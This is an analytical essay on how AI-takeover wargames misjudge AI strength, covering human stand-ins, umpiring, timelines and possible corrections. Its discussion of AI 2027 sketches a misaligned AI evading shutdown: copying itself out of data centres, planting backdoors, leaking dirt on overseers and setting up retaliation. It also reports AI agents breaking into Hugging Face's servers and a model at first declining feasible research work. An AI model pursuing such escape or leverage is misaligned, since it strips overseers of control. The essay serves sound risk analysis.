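Even if designers resist every pressure to weaken the AI, it may still be weak because only humans can play it. Adler admitted that his plans as the AI were probably worse than a superintelligence's would be. This weakness is not playability bias, because nobody chose it to keep the game going, but it can move results in the same direction. It is also harder to detect. A designer's notes might record that someone cut the AI's copying rate from ten thousand to ten, but they cannot list the moves the AI player never thought of.

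### Characters smarter than their author

Science-fiction writers have the same difficulty. The novelist Vernor Vinge, quoted in the LessWrong entry *Vinge's Law*, once tried to write a story similar to one about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, writing, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them only as children or in disguise.

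AI exercises use similar devices. RAND's Robot Insurgency keeps its AI offstage, since the agents seize factories but never communicate. The AI Futures Project's exercise starts with something closer to a child, an AI that has only just overtaken human programmers. But that AI becomes more capable every round, and the same participant has to keep playing it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, turned Vinge's experience into the rule that characters cannot be much smarter than their authors. Anyone who knew exactly what a smarter mind would think would already be that smart. He allows that some tricks can partly avoid this limit. The novelist Larry Niven pointed out one, which is to have a character solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. This makes the character seem to think quickly, but Niven still found superhuman quality of thought very hard to write.

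The economist Thomas Schelling described a more general limit in a 1987 chapter on war games, which Conversable Economist (2020) quotes. Schelling wrote that nobody, however rigorous their analysis, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". He meant this as an argument for games, in which a rival player may act on an idea that an analyst working alone would miss.

Schelling's argument holds for AI exercises too, up to a point. Twelve people will think of more ideas than one person would, and whoever plays the AI may surprise the rest. But an idea beyond all twelve of them won't come up, and nobody will notice its absence.

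### Plans, speed and knowledge

A real AI could make better plans than the human playing it, even with the same facts and the same time to think. It could also think faster and run many copies of itself. It could know more too, since few participants are experts in cryptography, chip manufacturing and Chinese politics all at once.

Giving every role the same half-hour turn hides the AI's advantage in speed and numbers. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, each turn represents a few months. The AI player therefore has minutes to come up with months of the AI's thought, the reverse of Niven's trick, in which a novelist spends months on a few seconds of a character's thought.

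The human roles also stand for more than one person, so reducing each to a single player loses something too. Suppose a round covers two months, and the president has a thousand officials who each work eight hours a day for 40 days, or 320,000 hours in total. Ten thousand copies of an AI, running day and night for 60 days, work 14.4 million hours, which is 45 times as many. If each copy also thinks ten times as fast as a person, the ratio is 450 to 1. These numbers are invented, and a thousand mediocre advisers do not add up to one brilliant one, but the game gives both sides the same half-hour turn, so its ratio is 1 to 1 whatever the true ratio is.

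The AI player can describe this advantage but can't use it. The player can tell the umpire that ten thousand copies are searching for a flaw in the Pentagon's networks, but can't find an actual flaw.

### An amateur in place of a chess engine

Chess gives a rough idea of how much a human stand-in could cost the AI. The Elo system predicts a player's average score against an opponent from the difference between their ratings, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

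expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))

A chess engine rated 3,600 is 800 points ahead of a grandmaster rated 2,800, so its expected score against the grandmaster is 1 / (1 + 10⁻²), or about 99 per cent. If a club player rated 1,800 chooses the moves in the engine's place, that side is 1,000 points behind, and its expected score falls to 1 / (1 + 10^2.5), or about 0.3 per cent. Someone who saw only the club player's results would wrongly conclude that engines are no threat to grandmasters.

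A much better stand-in would not help a great deal. A master rated 2,400 would still score only 9 per cent.

In most exercises, though, the president is also played by a stand-in. If one club player rated 1,800 replaces the engine and another replaces the grandmaster, each should score 50 per cent, even though nobody tuned the contest to be even. The result doesn't show how the engine would do against the grandmaster. An exercise that draws the AI and government players from the same pool of participants may drift towards even odds for this reason alone.

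The comparison with chess is imperfect. Engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines, so 3,600 is only a loose guide to results against people. Chess also has fixed rules and a board both players can see in full, and politics has neither. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a novice cannot foresee a chess program's moves but does know that it won't reach out and upset the board. Nobody can be as sure what an AI with access to e-mail and money won't do, which makes the real problem worse than chess. But hidden information can also help people, because they can make plans where the AI cannot hear them.

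The two sides in chess also start with equal forces, whereas governments would start with almost all the military forces. Handicap games show how much such an advantage helps. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports on blitz matches between the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura and versions of the chess engine Leela built to play with missing pieces. Nakamura lost 14–2 when Leela started without a knight. He still lost 9.5–4.5 when it started without a rook, although he had expected the larger handicap to make more difference.

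In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), the human players with an extra rook won no game in which another engine rated their accuracy below 97 per cent. Leela kept the position chaotic until they overlooked something. Strong grandmasters can beat it at blitz when it gives up its queen for only a knight, but average ones cannot, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). People also do better in slower games. A superior opponent can therefore lose to people who have enough resources and time, but an exercise designer has to guess both quantities.

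### The umpire's dilemma

Even a brilliant AI player would need an umpire who could recognise a brilliant move. Suppose the players have disconnected a data centre from every network, and the AI player says that a superintelligence would find a way out but cannot say how. If the umpire refuses the move because nobody can specify it, the AI can do only what people in the room can think of, and the exercise understates its strength. If the umpire allows it, the AI escapes because the umpire believed before the game that it could, and the outcome only repeats that opinion.

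The players in Washington took the second course when they counted the AI hiding on a few computers as the winner. Their reasoning is defensible. *Vingean uncertainty*, another LessWrong entry, argues that people facing a much smarter agent should be less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the final outcome. Few spectators could have guessed the next move of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, but any of them could have predicted that it would beat an amateur.

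But the spectators had seen Deep Blue's results. An umpire has no record of superhuman AIs escaping from governments, so any confidence that one would escape has to come from a theory of what intelligence can do. If the exercise is meant to provide evidence about that theory, the umpire cannot also use it to decide the result.

Evidence from narrower tasks can help when the task resembles the disputed move. For example, an umpire ruling on a secret flaw in an encryption system has had relevant evidence since July 2026.

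### What the specialists missed in HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher working with it was not a specialist in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave project management advice.

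HAWK hides its secret key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Two mathematicians, Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles, had already shown that an attacker who knew a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could recover the key by solving a problem of about half the size. They had not shown that an attacker could find such a symmetry in HAWK, but Claude found one.

The attack cut the expected work of breaking HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had offered as a target, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) gives the expected running time as three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The versions intended for real use remained impractical to break. The designers still withdrew HAWK the day after the announcement, because doubling its parameters to restore its security would have made it uncompetitive.

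In an exercise held that spring, the AI player might have announced two discoveries, a serious flaw in HAWK and a practical attack on AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic. Only the HAWK claim would have been true, because Claude's AES result just sped up an impractical attack on a version with seven of the cipher's ten rounds. An umpire would therefore have been wrong to accept both claims or to reject both. The umpire might have guessed that the HAWK claim was more plausible, since HAWK had withstood two years of attacks and AES a quarter of a century, but that history could not have settled either claim.

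The umpire also could not have checked in time. The HAWK attack is easy to verify because anyone can run the code and see whether it produces valid signatures, but the AES result took the model about a week to find and two researchers nearly a month to confirm. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptography researcher's blog post, warns that models are even better at producing misleading results that look real than at producing real ones. An umpire who is easily impressed by ingenious plans would therefore make the AI too strong.

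People could have thought of the HAWK attack. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), van Gent believes that he and Pulles were one modest step short of it. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, recalls three or four earlier attacks that came very close. A person reached similar results later that week, although knowing that an attack existed may have helped. According to the blog post, the attack uses no fundamentally new mathematics and mainly applies familiar tools more thoroughly than anyone had before.

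The case is therefore better evidence for the gaps in speed and knowledge than for plans that no human could conceive. Those gaps still limit the person playing the AI. If specialists can miss a step for two years, a participant with half an hour will miss many.

The task also suited the AI unusually well. The relevant research was public, a failed attempt wasted only computing time, a program could confirm success, and nobody was trying to stop the search. Seizing power would offer few of these advantages, and one failed attempt might alert everybody.

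Claude's own search included failures of imagination. Two copies of Claude investigated the key idea behind the HAWK attack, and one dismissed it as infeasible before the other made it work. With AES, Claude at first refused to look for an improvement because it considered one impossible, and a researcher had to keep pushing it. The HAWK case therefore doesn't support an umpire's assumption that an AI will always find a way if one exists.

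### Where more intelligence may add little

Physical delay limits what fast thinking can achieve. Suppose a takeover needs 20 days of planning at human speed and 80 days for factories to build robots. An AI that plans a thousand times as fast as people still needs just over 80 days. If the plan needed 80 days of thought and 20 of construction, the same AI would finish in about 20. An exercise that gives the AI one slow move per turn is therefore much less misleading about a robot army than about a hacking campaign, and a clever AI would presumably look for plans that don't depend on factories.

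Secrecy also limits a smarter opponent's advantage if people can keep the secret, because no amount of reasoning reveals hidden information with certainty. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a committee locks the shared memory of a misaligned AI called Agent-4. Daniel Kokotajlo has said he hopes such a committee would decide out of the AI's sight and act before it could respond. A critic replied that the lock would take planning, coding and testing, all while Agent-4 was in charge of the company's cybersecurity.

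Politics may also be too unpredictable for great skill to make much difference. *Playing in the dark*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares shaping history to poker, where a strong professional's edge over a competent player is about 5 per cent of the money wagered and luck outweighs skill for roughly the first hundred thousand hands. Some disputes also have no clever solution. The Vatican and the Chinese Communist Party both claim the right to appoint Catholic bishops in China, and the essay expresses doubt that a superintelligence could design a way to settle this.

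An AI that wanted power would not have to settle the dispute, though. The AIs in the "Optimal China" run gained influence from conflicts between people without resolving them. An AI with many copies could also compete in many places at once. If it had a 55 per cent chance in each of 101 contests for influence over ministries and companies, it would have an 84 per cent chance of winning a majority of them. With 1,001 contests, that chance would be over 99.9 per cent. These figures assume that the contests are independent. If one scandal could turn everyone against the AI at once, its overall chance would be closer to the 55 per cent it has in a single contest.

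Forecasting is one of the few political skills that researchers can score. In July 2026 the best AI systems matched superforecasters, the people with the strongest forecasting records, in the ranking described in Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* estimates that when a prediction market gives a 50 per cent chance to something that will happen, the best possible AI would give it between 54 and 62 per cent on average. The 62 per cent figure assumes that top forecasters fall as far short of perfection as top chess players do.

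Those estimates are back-of-envelope extrapolations from earlier improvements, and their author calls even such gains exciting. But they suggest that an umpire should hesitate before letting the AI predict how twelve governments will react to an event six months away. The AI may not need to predict that far ahead. Astral Codex Ten compares the problem to weather, which nobody can forecast six months ahead, although six-day forecasts have improved greatly since 1990. An AI that could foresee only the next week but revised its plan every hour might still outmanoeuvre a cabinet that met once a week.

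Persuasion is harder to score and matters more in the exercises that AIs have won. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal technology", made sceptical predictions about AI forecasting and persuasion. *AI is not normal technology* argues that events have falsified these predictions or soon will. Matching the best forecasters does not settle the argument, because the disagreement is about how far AI could surpass people.

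### Whose moves were missing?

A critic of *AI 2027* asked why Agent-4 had not prepared for the committee's decision. The critic suggested that Agent-4 could have let a competitor steal a copy of it, planted a backdoor in the company's network, or leaked evidence of wrongdoing by committee members and staff who favoured safety. These strategies had never come up in the wargames. Kokotajlo, who replied for the project, called the objection the best his team had received so far.

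All of these were moves the AI could have made. If they would have worked, leaving them out made the AI look weaker in those games than it should have. Kokotajlo was not sure they would have been safe for Agent-4. He thought the backdoor and the theft were probably riskier than political influence, which already features in the scenario's other ending.

However, the critic was a human reader with time to think, so the players had missed ideas that a human could think of, as van Gent and Pulles had with HAWK. Schelling expected other people to fill this kind of gap, as this reader did.

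People playing governments miss good moves for the same reasons, as the team playing China in "Optimal China" may have done. A real president has advisers, lawyers and intelligence agencies to suggest options, while a participant playing one has half an hour and the people sitting nearby. Limited imagination therefore weakens both sides, and its effect on the outcome depends on which side it weakens more.

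Suppose that in a given month the AI has twenty good moves and the government has ten, but the participants playing each side find only five. The AI loses fifteen options and the government loses five, so the game makes the government look stronger against the AI than it would be. The bias would reverse if the government had more good moves than the AI, perhaps because of its police, courts and control of the electricity supply.

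## Which design choices make the AI look too strong?

When a government misses its best moves, the AI looks stronger than it would be in reality. Designers can also make the AI look too strong, because a good session needs danger as well as an even contest. If the AI improved slowly, broke down often and otherwise followed instructions, a dozen players would have little to do in a four-hour session.

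Research on role-play also steers designers towards alarming scenarios. Avin and colleagues say the method suits problems where, among other conditions, people expect large changes and the decision-makers are in conflict. That is sensible advice, since nobody needs a role-play to project a steady trend. But designers who follow it will rarely build an exercise about a future in which AI changes little or governments agree. Someone who read the report of every AI exercise would probably get too alarming a picture, even if each game were accurate about the future it covered.

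### A pace the designers did not expect

The designers of Intelligence Rising knowingly made AI progress faster than their median estimates when they built the structured version in 2019. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that the aim was for players to conclude that AI might advance faster than they had assumed, not that the game's timetable was accurate.

Avin and colleagues also had practical reasons for making the technology arrive early. They doubted that they could run a realistic role-play set in the politics of 2050 or 2100, so they set its arrival while today's governments and rivalries were still recognisable. A faster pace also made the game more dramatic, and they thought decision-makers should prepare in case the change did come within decades. One of the early free-form games ended in 2035 with AGI in existence, unemployment at 17.1 per cent and the first 10,000 residents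 about to reach a Chinese city on Mars.

Five years after building the structured game, the designers found, "to our chagrin", that its sped-up pace had been more accurate than the pace they had expected. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also point to a 2022 forecasting tournament whose participants forecast too low on every question about AI benchmarks and computing power that came due in 2024 or 2025.

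A choice made partly for drama had therefore brought the game closer to reality. Restoring the designers' honest estimates in 2020 would have made it less accurate. Until events can be compared with the game, a critic can show that designers departed from their own expectations, but not that this made the game less accurate. The designers were also lucky, because wanting drama doesn't help anyone find the right pace. They were judging their own game, and only on progress up to 2024. Their verdict doesn't settle whether AI will reach the top of the technology tree on the game's schedule, or how dangerous it will be if it does.

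*AI 2027* has a milder version of the same feature. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. An exercise that uses the scenario's dates therefore gives people less time than the forecasters thought they would probably have.

In the same game, a designer can make the AI too strong by bringing superhuman AI forward ten years and too weak by allowing it only one move per turn.

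### Opening in the middle of a crisis

The AI Futures Project's exercise starts late, so players can't do anything that people could have done in the preceding years, such as training inspectors, hardening data centres or negotiating a treaty before either side was desperate. The AI Futures Project chose that starting point based on its predictions rather than for dramatic effect. For example, it thinks no AI company's security is likely to become good enough in the near future to keep China from stealing the AI.

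Starting an exercise after the crisis has begun lowers the human win rate, because it leaves out the cases where people would have prevented the crisis. The umpires in Millennium Challenge had the opposite effect, raising the win rate by removing an early defeat. Suppose preparation has a 30 per cent chance of preventing the crisis altogether, and people win 20 per cent of the crises that do occur. Their overall chance is then 44 per cent (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), but an exercise that always opens in the crisis will show 20 per cent.

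A late start also removes less preparation time when people play closer to the start date. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, starting in April 2027 meant skipping two years, but a group that plays in December 2026 skips only four months. The start is nearly fair for that group if the scenario's dates are about right, because real governments have already used or wasted most of the time. If the dates are too early, the exercise still leaves out years of preparation time that people will have.

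RAND's scripts go further, because the AI has already done much of the hard work before anyone responds. Each scenario has to present an acute crisis, which usually gets worse in the second turn. Smith and colleagues write that they "chose to lean into the risk of the loss of control", although they say it is unclear how that might happen. They had little choice if they wanted a discussion, because a committee would have nothing to discuss if engineers had already caught the rogue agents.

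The script shows what officials would lack after an escape, but not how likely an escape is. If that chance were 5 per cent, people would avoid this disaster at least 95 per cent of the time, however hopeless their position would be after an escape. Some RAND groups do discuss the missing years, because the facilitator asks them to "backcast", or work out what someone could have done beforehand.

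### Success by announcement

Kwa saw AIs win a game largely by persuasion, but was unsure that real AIs would be so persuasive. The game format gives some grounds for that doubt, because an umpire can rule that the AI has persuaded a parliament without anyone hearing its speech.

When the AI player tries to persuade a participant face to face, the participant has no career to lose and no staff to raise the alarm, and may want to see what happens next. But participants also know that someone in the room may be playing a hostile AI, which should make them harder to fool than an official who has relied on a helpful assistant for years. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

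Announcing a plan also hides the ways it could go wrong. Suppose a hacking campaign has 20 secret steps, and the AI has a 5 per cent chance of giving itself away at each. It stays hidden through all 20 in only 36 per cent of cases (0.95²⁰). If the player describes the whole campaign in one sentence and the umpire rolls once at 95 per cent, the AI looks much better at staying hidden than it is. Rolling an ordinary die for every step can make the AI look too weak instead, so its strength in the game may depend on how many steps the umpire happens to divide its plans into.

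When one person plays thousands of AI copies, the copies also cooperate perfectly. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from a series of essays by individual authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicts that real AI workforces will be less orderly. It predicts that combining the work of many AIs will take more and more computing power, and that some AIs will persuade others to rebel. It also predicts that AIs in 2027 will try to escape and will fall for traps set by their operators.

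An AI player has little reason to act out such blunders, although each one would warn people. But leaving them out may not matter much, because the essay also predicts that hardly anyone except alignment researchers would care.

Physical and political delays are also easy to leave out. The MIRI essay argues that a story written one plausible step at a time will run too fast, for the same reason that building projects run late. If a plan has six stages and each has an 80 per cent chance of finishing on time, the chance that all six do is only 26 per cent. An umpire who always picks the most likely result will never rule that a war, a scandal or a chip shortage delays the AI. Surprises can also help the AI by distracting governments, but the essay's author thinks they can slow AI development more than they can speed it up.

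### Worried umpires and worried presidents

The stated purposes of Intelligence Rising are to explore possible futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. Its facilitators recruited new facilitators through their professional networks, and groups of players mostly heard about the game by word of mouth. Five of the 43 games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk.

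RAND looked first for officials whose offices dealt with AI. It then added agencies that AGI might affect, people who had shown an interest in the subject, and names suggested by its own AI policy experts. This is a reasonable way to find informed players, but it may leave out officials who have never thought about AI and who could run much of the response to a real crisis.

Worry about AI can affect the result in either direction, depending on who feels it. A worried umpire may accept an AI's plan that a sceptic would question. A worried participant playing the president may act on a warning that a real president would ignore, which helps the human side.

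Designers' pessimism can also hide playability bias. Suppose a designer thinks the human side has a 10 per cent chance of winning, then weakens the AI until the human side wins 30 per cent of games. That change raises the human win rate by 20 points, but if the true chance is 60 per cent, the rate is still 30 points too low.

Running the games may deepen their designers' pessimism. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that their concern about an AI race grew significantly over years of facilitating. They may have learned something from watching hundreds of people make these decisions. But they were also partly reacting to their own assumption, because they had built the race into the game.

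### The urge to do something

Players tend to act when a real government would wait. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, include "a strong bias toward action that runs contrary to reality" among the problems of wargames. Both are analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They do not measure the bias, but it may arise because players are prompted to act every turn, and people who have travelled to take part may not want to spend a turn waiting.

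Acting quickly can help or hurt people, depending on whom they act against. Participants in Robot Insurgency leaned towards more aggressive responses when they did not know whether further attacks were coming. Aggression against an infected data centre may stop an AI that a real committee would still be discussing, while aggression against China may start a war that no real president would have risked. The players in Washington who unplugged the world's servers may have achieved an unrealistically decisive rescue, even though they judged that it came too late.

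The same urge probably affects the AI player, who is unlikely to want to spend the whole game being helpful. The goals the designer gives that player could matter a great deal. League and Dawson ran a crisis game in which language models played two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. The models avoided war when they set their own goals, even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. But they used nuclear weapons when the designers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

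League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they treat the effect of the goal as a hypothesis. People might also respond differently. But if a designer gives the AI player a goal such as "gain power", a takeover is unsurprising and isn't evidence that real AIs want power. The AI Futures Project reduces this problem by rolling for the AI's goals, some of which are benign.

Familiar stories may also influence play. In Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran with language models, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. Someone who has recently read *AI 2027* and is playing the AI may similarly follow that story regardless of earlier events in the game.

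### Critics who pull AI 2027 in opposite directions

Because the AI Futures Project's exercise takes its pace and opening from *AI 2027*, criticism of the scenario often applies to the exercise too. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the leading AI's capabilities grow rapidly while everyone else's defences barely improve. In the scenario's darker ending, an AI kills most people in 2030 with germs that spread quietly until it triggers them, even though cures for cancer and ageing arrive by 2029 in the same scenario.

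Vitalik argues that a world with such advanced medicine would also have better air filtering, instant tests and stronger immune defences. He guesses that these would cut the spread of an airborne disease by factors of about 4, 3 and 1.5, or 18 altogether, which he thinks would stop even measles. He similarly argues that developers could defend against hacking by running a superhuman bug-finder on their code before releasing it. He proposes countering persuasion by giving people a slightly weaker AI to check what a stronger one tells them. Even imperfect defences might deter the AI from attacking at all if they gave its attack a good chance of partly failing.

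Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that in this ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to people, so the AIs that design the defences are misaligned too and could leave out whatever would stop a takeover. Tom Davidson, who joined the discussion, thought such sabotage would be risky because staff could ask the AI for its 50 most promising defensive projects and compare them with a list from human experts to see what it had missed. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what a gap in the AI's list meant.

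The way an exercise assigns roles can determine whether loyal AIs protect people from hostile ones. If one participant plays every AI, this can happen only if that participant is willing to play against themselves.

Kokotajlo conceded that reality would probably be messier than the scenario, though he still expected the AI to win. He and his co-authors had been "under pressure to keep things simple and wordcount low". That pressure resembles the need to keep an exercise playable, but here it made the AI's victory tidier.

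Inference magazine's *Review: AI 2027* (2025) argues that the scenario's AI becomes too capable too soon. *AI 2027* assumes that an AI as good as a company's best programmer would make research five times as fast. The reviewer expects between 1.2 and three times, because AI companies are short of computing power for experiments. If experiments take half of a project's time and nobody can speed them up, even instant programming would only double the pace. The review was written in spring 2025 and its doubts about timing are now out of date, but its argument about research speed does not depend on timing.

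The reviewer also finds the leaders too reckless. In the scenario, the committee overseeing the leading AI is "jubilant" at the prospect of a decisive victory over China. The reviewer thinks real governments would be frightened of upsetting the nuclear balance, and would have found the scenario scarier if everyone had made defensible decisions and things had still gone wrong. In an exercise, the players make the leaders' decisions, so this criticism applies only if they are equally reckless.

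The MIRI essay makes the opposite criticism of the scenario. Its author considers only the darker ending realistic and says that the hopeful one, in which people shut down the misaligned Agent-4 before it escapes, contains "wildly optimistic miracles". The essay argues that Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027*, seen the danger and prepared for it. It could have copied itself out of its data centres and set up systems to retaliate if anyone switched it off. Several countries might also have been willing to host it in return for its help.

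The essay is just as doubtful about the people. It predicts that American and Chinese leaders would treat misalignment as an ordinary management problem, that both would cheat on any agreement, and that enthusiasts would take the models to other countries if both sides paused. If those predictions are right, an exercise in which a president quickly grasps the danger and negotiates a lasting pause would overestimate people.

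Criticism from both sides does not show that *AI 2027* is about right. The critics object to different parts of the scenario, and some of their objections are compatible. An AI could arrive later than the scenario predicts and still be more cunning than the one it depicts.

### Which way the errors add up

A design choice can matter greatly in one exercise and hardly at all in another. The three best-documented exercises differ in ways that make them unlikely to be biased in the same direction.

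| Design choice | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures Project's exercise | Robot Insurgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to prepare | Years | Months | None before the attack |
| How AI progresses | Faster than the designers expected | On the schedule forecast in *AI 2027* | The script decides |
| What the AI can do | Nothing of its own; a die decides whether it is safe | Whatever one participant thinks of and the umpire allows | It has already spread by the second turn |
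| What people can do | Two policy actions per team each turn | Anything plausible in a turn of about half an hour | Give advice |

Distortions that pull in opposite directions partly cancel, and the larger one determines whether the exercise is too hopeful or too gloomy. Suppose an accurate game would give people even odds of winning. Restricting the AI to one move per turn triples those odds, and a late start halves them. The result is odds of 3 to 2, so people win 60 per cent of games and the exercise is too hopeful. If the late start cut their odds to a fifth instead, the result would be 3 to 5. People would then win about 38 per cent of games, and the exercise would be too gloomy even though the AI was still restricted to one move per turn.

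Whether the AI Futures Project's exercise makes the AI look too strong or too weak depends heavily on what governments would do with more time. If they would waste it, starting the exercise late hardly disadvantages the human side, and the AI player's slow turns and limited imagination probably make the exercise too hopeful. But the late start could outweigh those two limits if governments would use the time to secure data centres and agree on inspections.

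In Intelligence Rising, the rushed timetable puts the human side at a disadvantage, but the AI's inability to plan or hide before deployment may help them. The odds the facilitator sets for a safe AI could outweigh both effects. Participants in Robot Insurgency may come away overestimating how likely an AI is to escape and underestimating how hard it would be to hold a meeting after an escape.

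## Which corrections would work, and what would they cost?

Correcting one distortion can make an exercise less accurate if another distortion was offsetting it. In the earlier example, which combined a slowed-down AI with a late start, people won 60 per cent of games, when they would have won 50 per cent in an accurate game. If a designer stopped slowing the AI but kept the late start, the human win rate would fall to 33 per cent, going from 10 points too high to 17 points too low.

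Corrections that only add information about what happened carry no such risk, and most are cheap. Changes to the game itself need more care. Military wargamers have proposed many such changes, but hardly anyone has tested them in an exercise about AI.

### Letting people lose

Designers have less reason to hold the AI back if players can score well even when the AI wins. In a scenario where the AI will almost certainly take over, designers could score the human team on how many days of warning it gives other countries, or how many hospitals still have power at the end. Some historical hobby games already use this kind of scoring, but applying it to AI takeovers is an extrapolation.

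Sponsors may resist this correction. Downes-Martin and colleagues list "Failure is an option" among the features of useful games, but they observe that military organisations are "not wired to fail" and avoid games they could lose. Players may be more tolerant. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, repeats a rule of thumb among wargamers that players accept a defeat if they understand why they lost, though he could not trace it to a published source and has not tested it.

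Players can also exploit a new score. A team judged on warning time could raise the alarm at every rumour, so the designer would have to deduct points for false alarms. If the designer has made victory impossible, a human win rate of zero is no better evidence than a 50 per cent rate in a fully tuned game.

A simpler correction follows from Millennium Challenge. If the AI wins in the first hour, the umpire can record an AI victory and then restart from an earlier point so the players can continue. The report lists the restarted game as a practice session. This takes almost no extra effort, but the organisers have to keep the practice session out of the win rate.

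### Starting earlier

Organisers could reduce the bias caused by starting late by running two linked sessions. The first would cover the years when governments can still train inspectors or secure data centres, and the second would start from the position the players had reached. If the players prevented the crisis, the organisers would report a human win, even if the group went on to play a crisis for practice.

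*It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a military example of how much a game's opening matters. If the game begins with China fully mobilised and American forces out of position, "China always wins". CSIS suggests writing a series of scenarios with different openings, and *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* also suggests adjusting the starting conditions, but neither reports results from doing so.

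Starting the exercise earlier could make people look too competent, because participants know that a catastrophe is probably coming and will prepare for it more diligently than a real government would. Organisers could weaken that expectation by including some sessions in which no crisis occurs, though those sessions would be dull.

### A bigger team for the AI

The US Army War College faced a similar problem in 2019, when it wanted a game to show senior officers what a military AI could do for them. It asked two dozen officers and civilian experts how to represent a side that thinks better than its players do. Breaking Defense's *Simulating A Super Brain* (2019), whose author took part, describes their ideas. The umpire could give the AI's side more players, or use a chess clock to give it more time. Opponents could see only where the pieces stood a turn earlier, and their orders could take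 another turn to arrive. The AI's side could also post the board on the internet and collect hundreds of suggestions. The article reports no tests of these ideas.

A single person playing the AI in a catastrophe exercise lacks its speed, numbers and knowledge. Organizers could partly make up for this by having six people play the AI, giving them the scenario two weeks early, and telling the president's team about the AI's visible actions one turn late.

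Extra players and extra time would not close the gap. Six players with twice as long to think have twelve times the thinking time of one player, whereas the earlier comparison between an AI and a thousand officials gave a ratio of 450 to 1. The six players are also human, so they can't come up with ideas beyond human reach.

Some evidence suggests that extra help produces more options. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) compares a human council with one run by AI. The AI council recommended evacuation plans and a public communications strategy that the human council had not considered. The human players said afterwards that they would often have adopted such ideas if a staff member had raised them.

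That result is also a warning, because real presidents have staff. If organisers give the AI player five colleagues and leave the president alone, they replace one bias with another. They also have to guess how large each advantage should be. It is safer to fix these advantages before the first trial, because a designer could otherwise keep adjusting them until the game came out even.

### Writing the AI's abilities down first

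The designer can write down the AI's abilities before play, in terms an umpire can apply, so that the umpire doesn't weaken the AI whenever the session needs saving. An entry might read, "finds a usable flaw in a large company's network within a week in 60 to 80 per cent of attempts". Each entry would give its evidence and a date, because AI abilities change quickly. For example, a sheet written before July 2026 would have lacked the attack on HAWK.

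Downes-Martin and colleagues recommend something similar for military games. They want designers to document their assumptions about capabilities and test how much the result depends on the doubtful ones. They also warn that the owners of new technologies are sometimes unwilling to commit to specific effects. AI companies might be equally reluctant.

The designers should also record how often they expect people to win because, by definition, nobody can later measure playability bias without that estimate. Recording it takes five minutes.

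The main weakness of such a sheet is that evaluations test existing models, while most scenarios concern stronger ones. Someone still has to extrapolate, and a neat list of percentages can make the guess look like a measurement. The list will also omit abilities that nobody thought of. When the AI player proposes one, the umpire still has to rule on it, but can note that the ruling went beyond the sheet.

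### Who should judge, and by what rules?

The facilitator in the AI Futures Project's exercise is both a player and the umpire, and separating those jobs would be an easy improvement. For military games, Downes-Martin and colleagues would go further by keeping sponsors and advocates of the plan being tested off the umpiring team, having the sponsor play the enemy, and bringing in outside monitors. By the same logic, an AI company shouldn't judge whether its own shutdown procedure works.

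Epstein tested how much the umpire's method matters, using an exercise about a real incident in July 2026 in which AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The players followed a script. Each action came with a claimed chance of success, which the umpire turned into a target number for a roll of a 20-sided die. Epstein then had different umpires rule again on 378 actions from nine games, keeping the actions and dice rolls the same.

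The original umpire was a rulebook, which calculated the target from the claimed odds and the arguments for and against. Epstein then gave the job to two language models, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Rerunning the same rulings with the same model changed 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes when the models could only adjust the rulebook's target, and 14 to 16 per cent when they set the target themselves. Replacing one model with the other changed only about 3 percentage points more outcomes than rerunning the same model, and nine games were too few to confirm that difference.

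A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successful actions rose by only eight because the reversals went both ways. Most of the changes were therefore not visible in the overall success rate. Some of the exercise's conclusions were also much more fragile than others. The conclusion that the next generation of AI agents takes up its predecessors' work rested on 15 rulings, and the number of games with that result changed every time a model repeated its rulings. Another rested on 190 rulings, and only one repeat affected it, in a single game.

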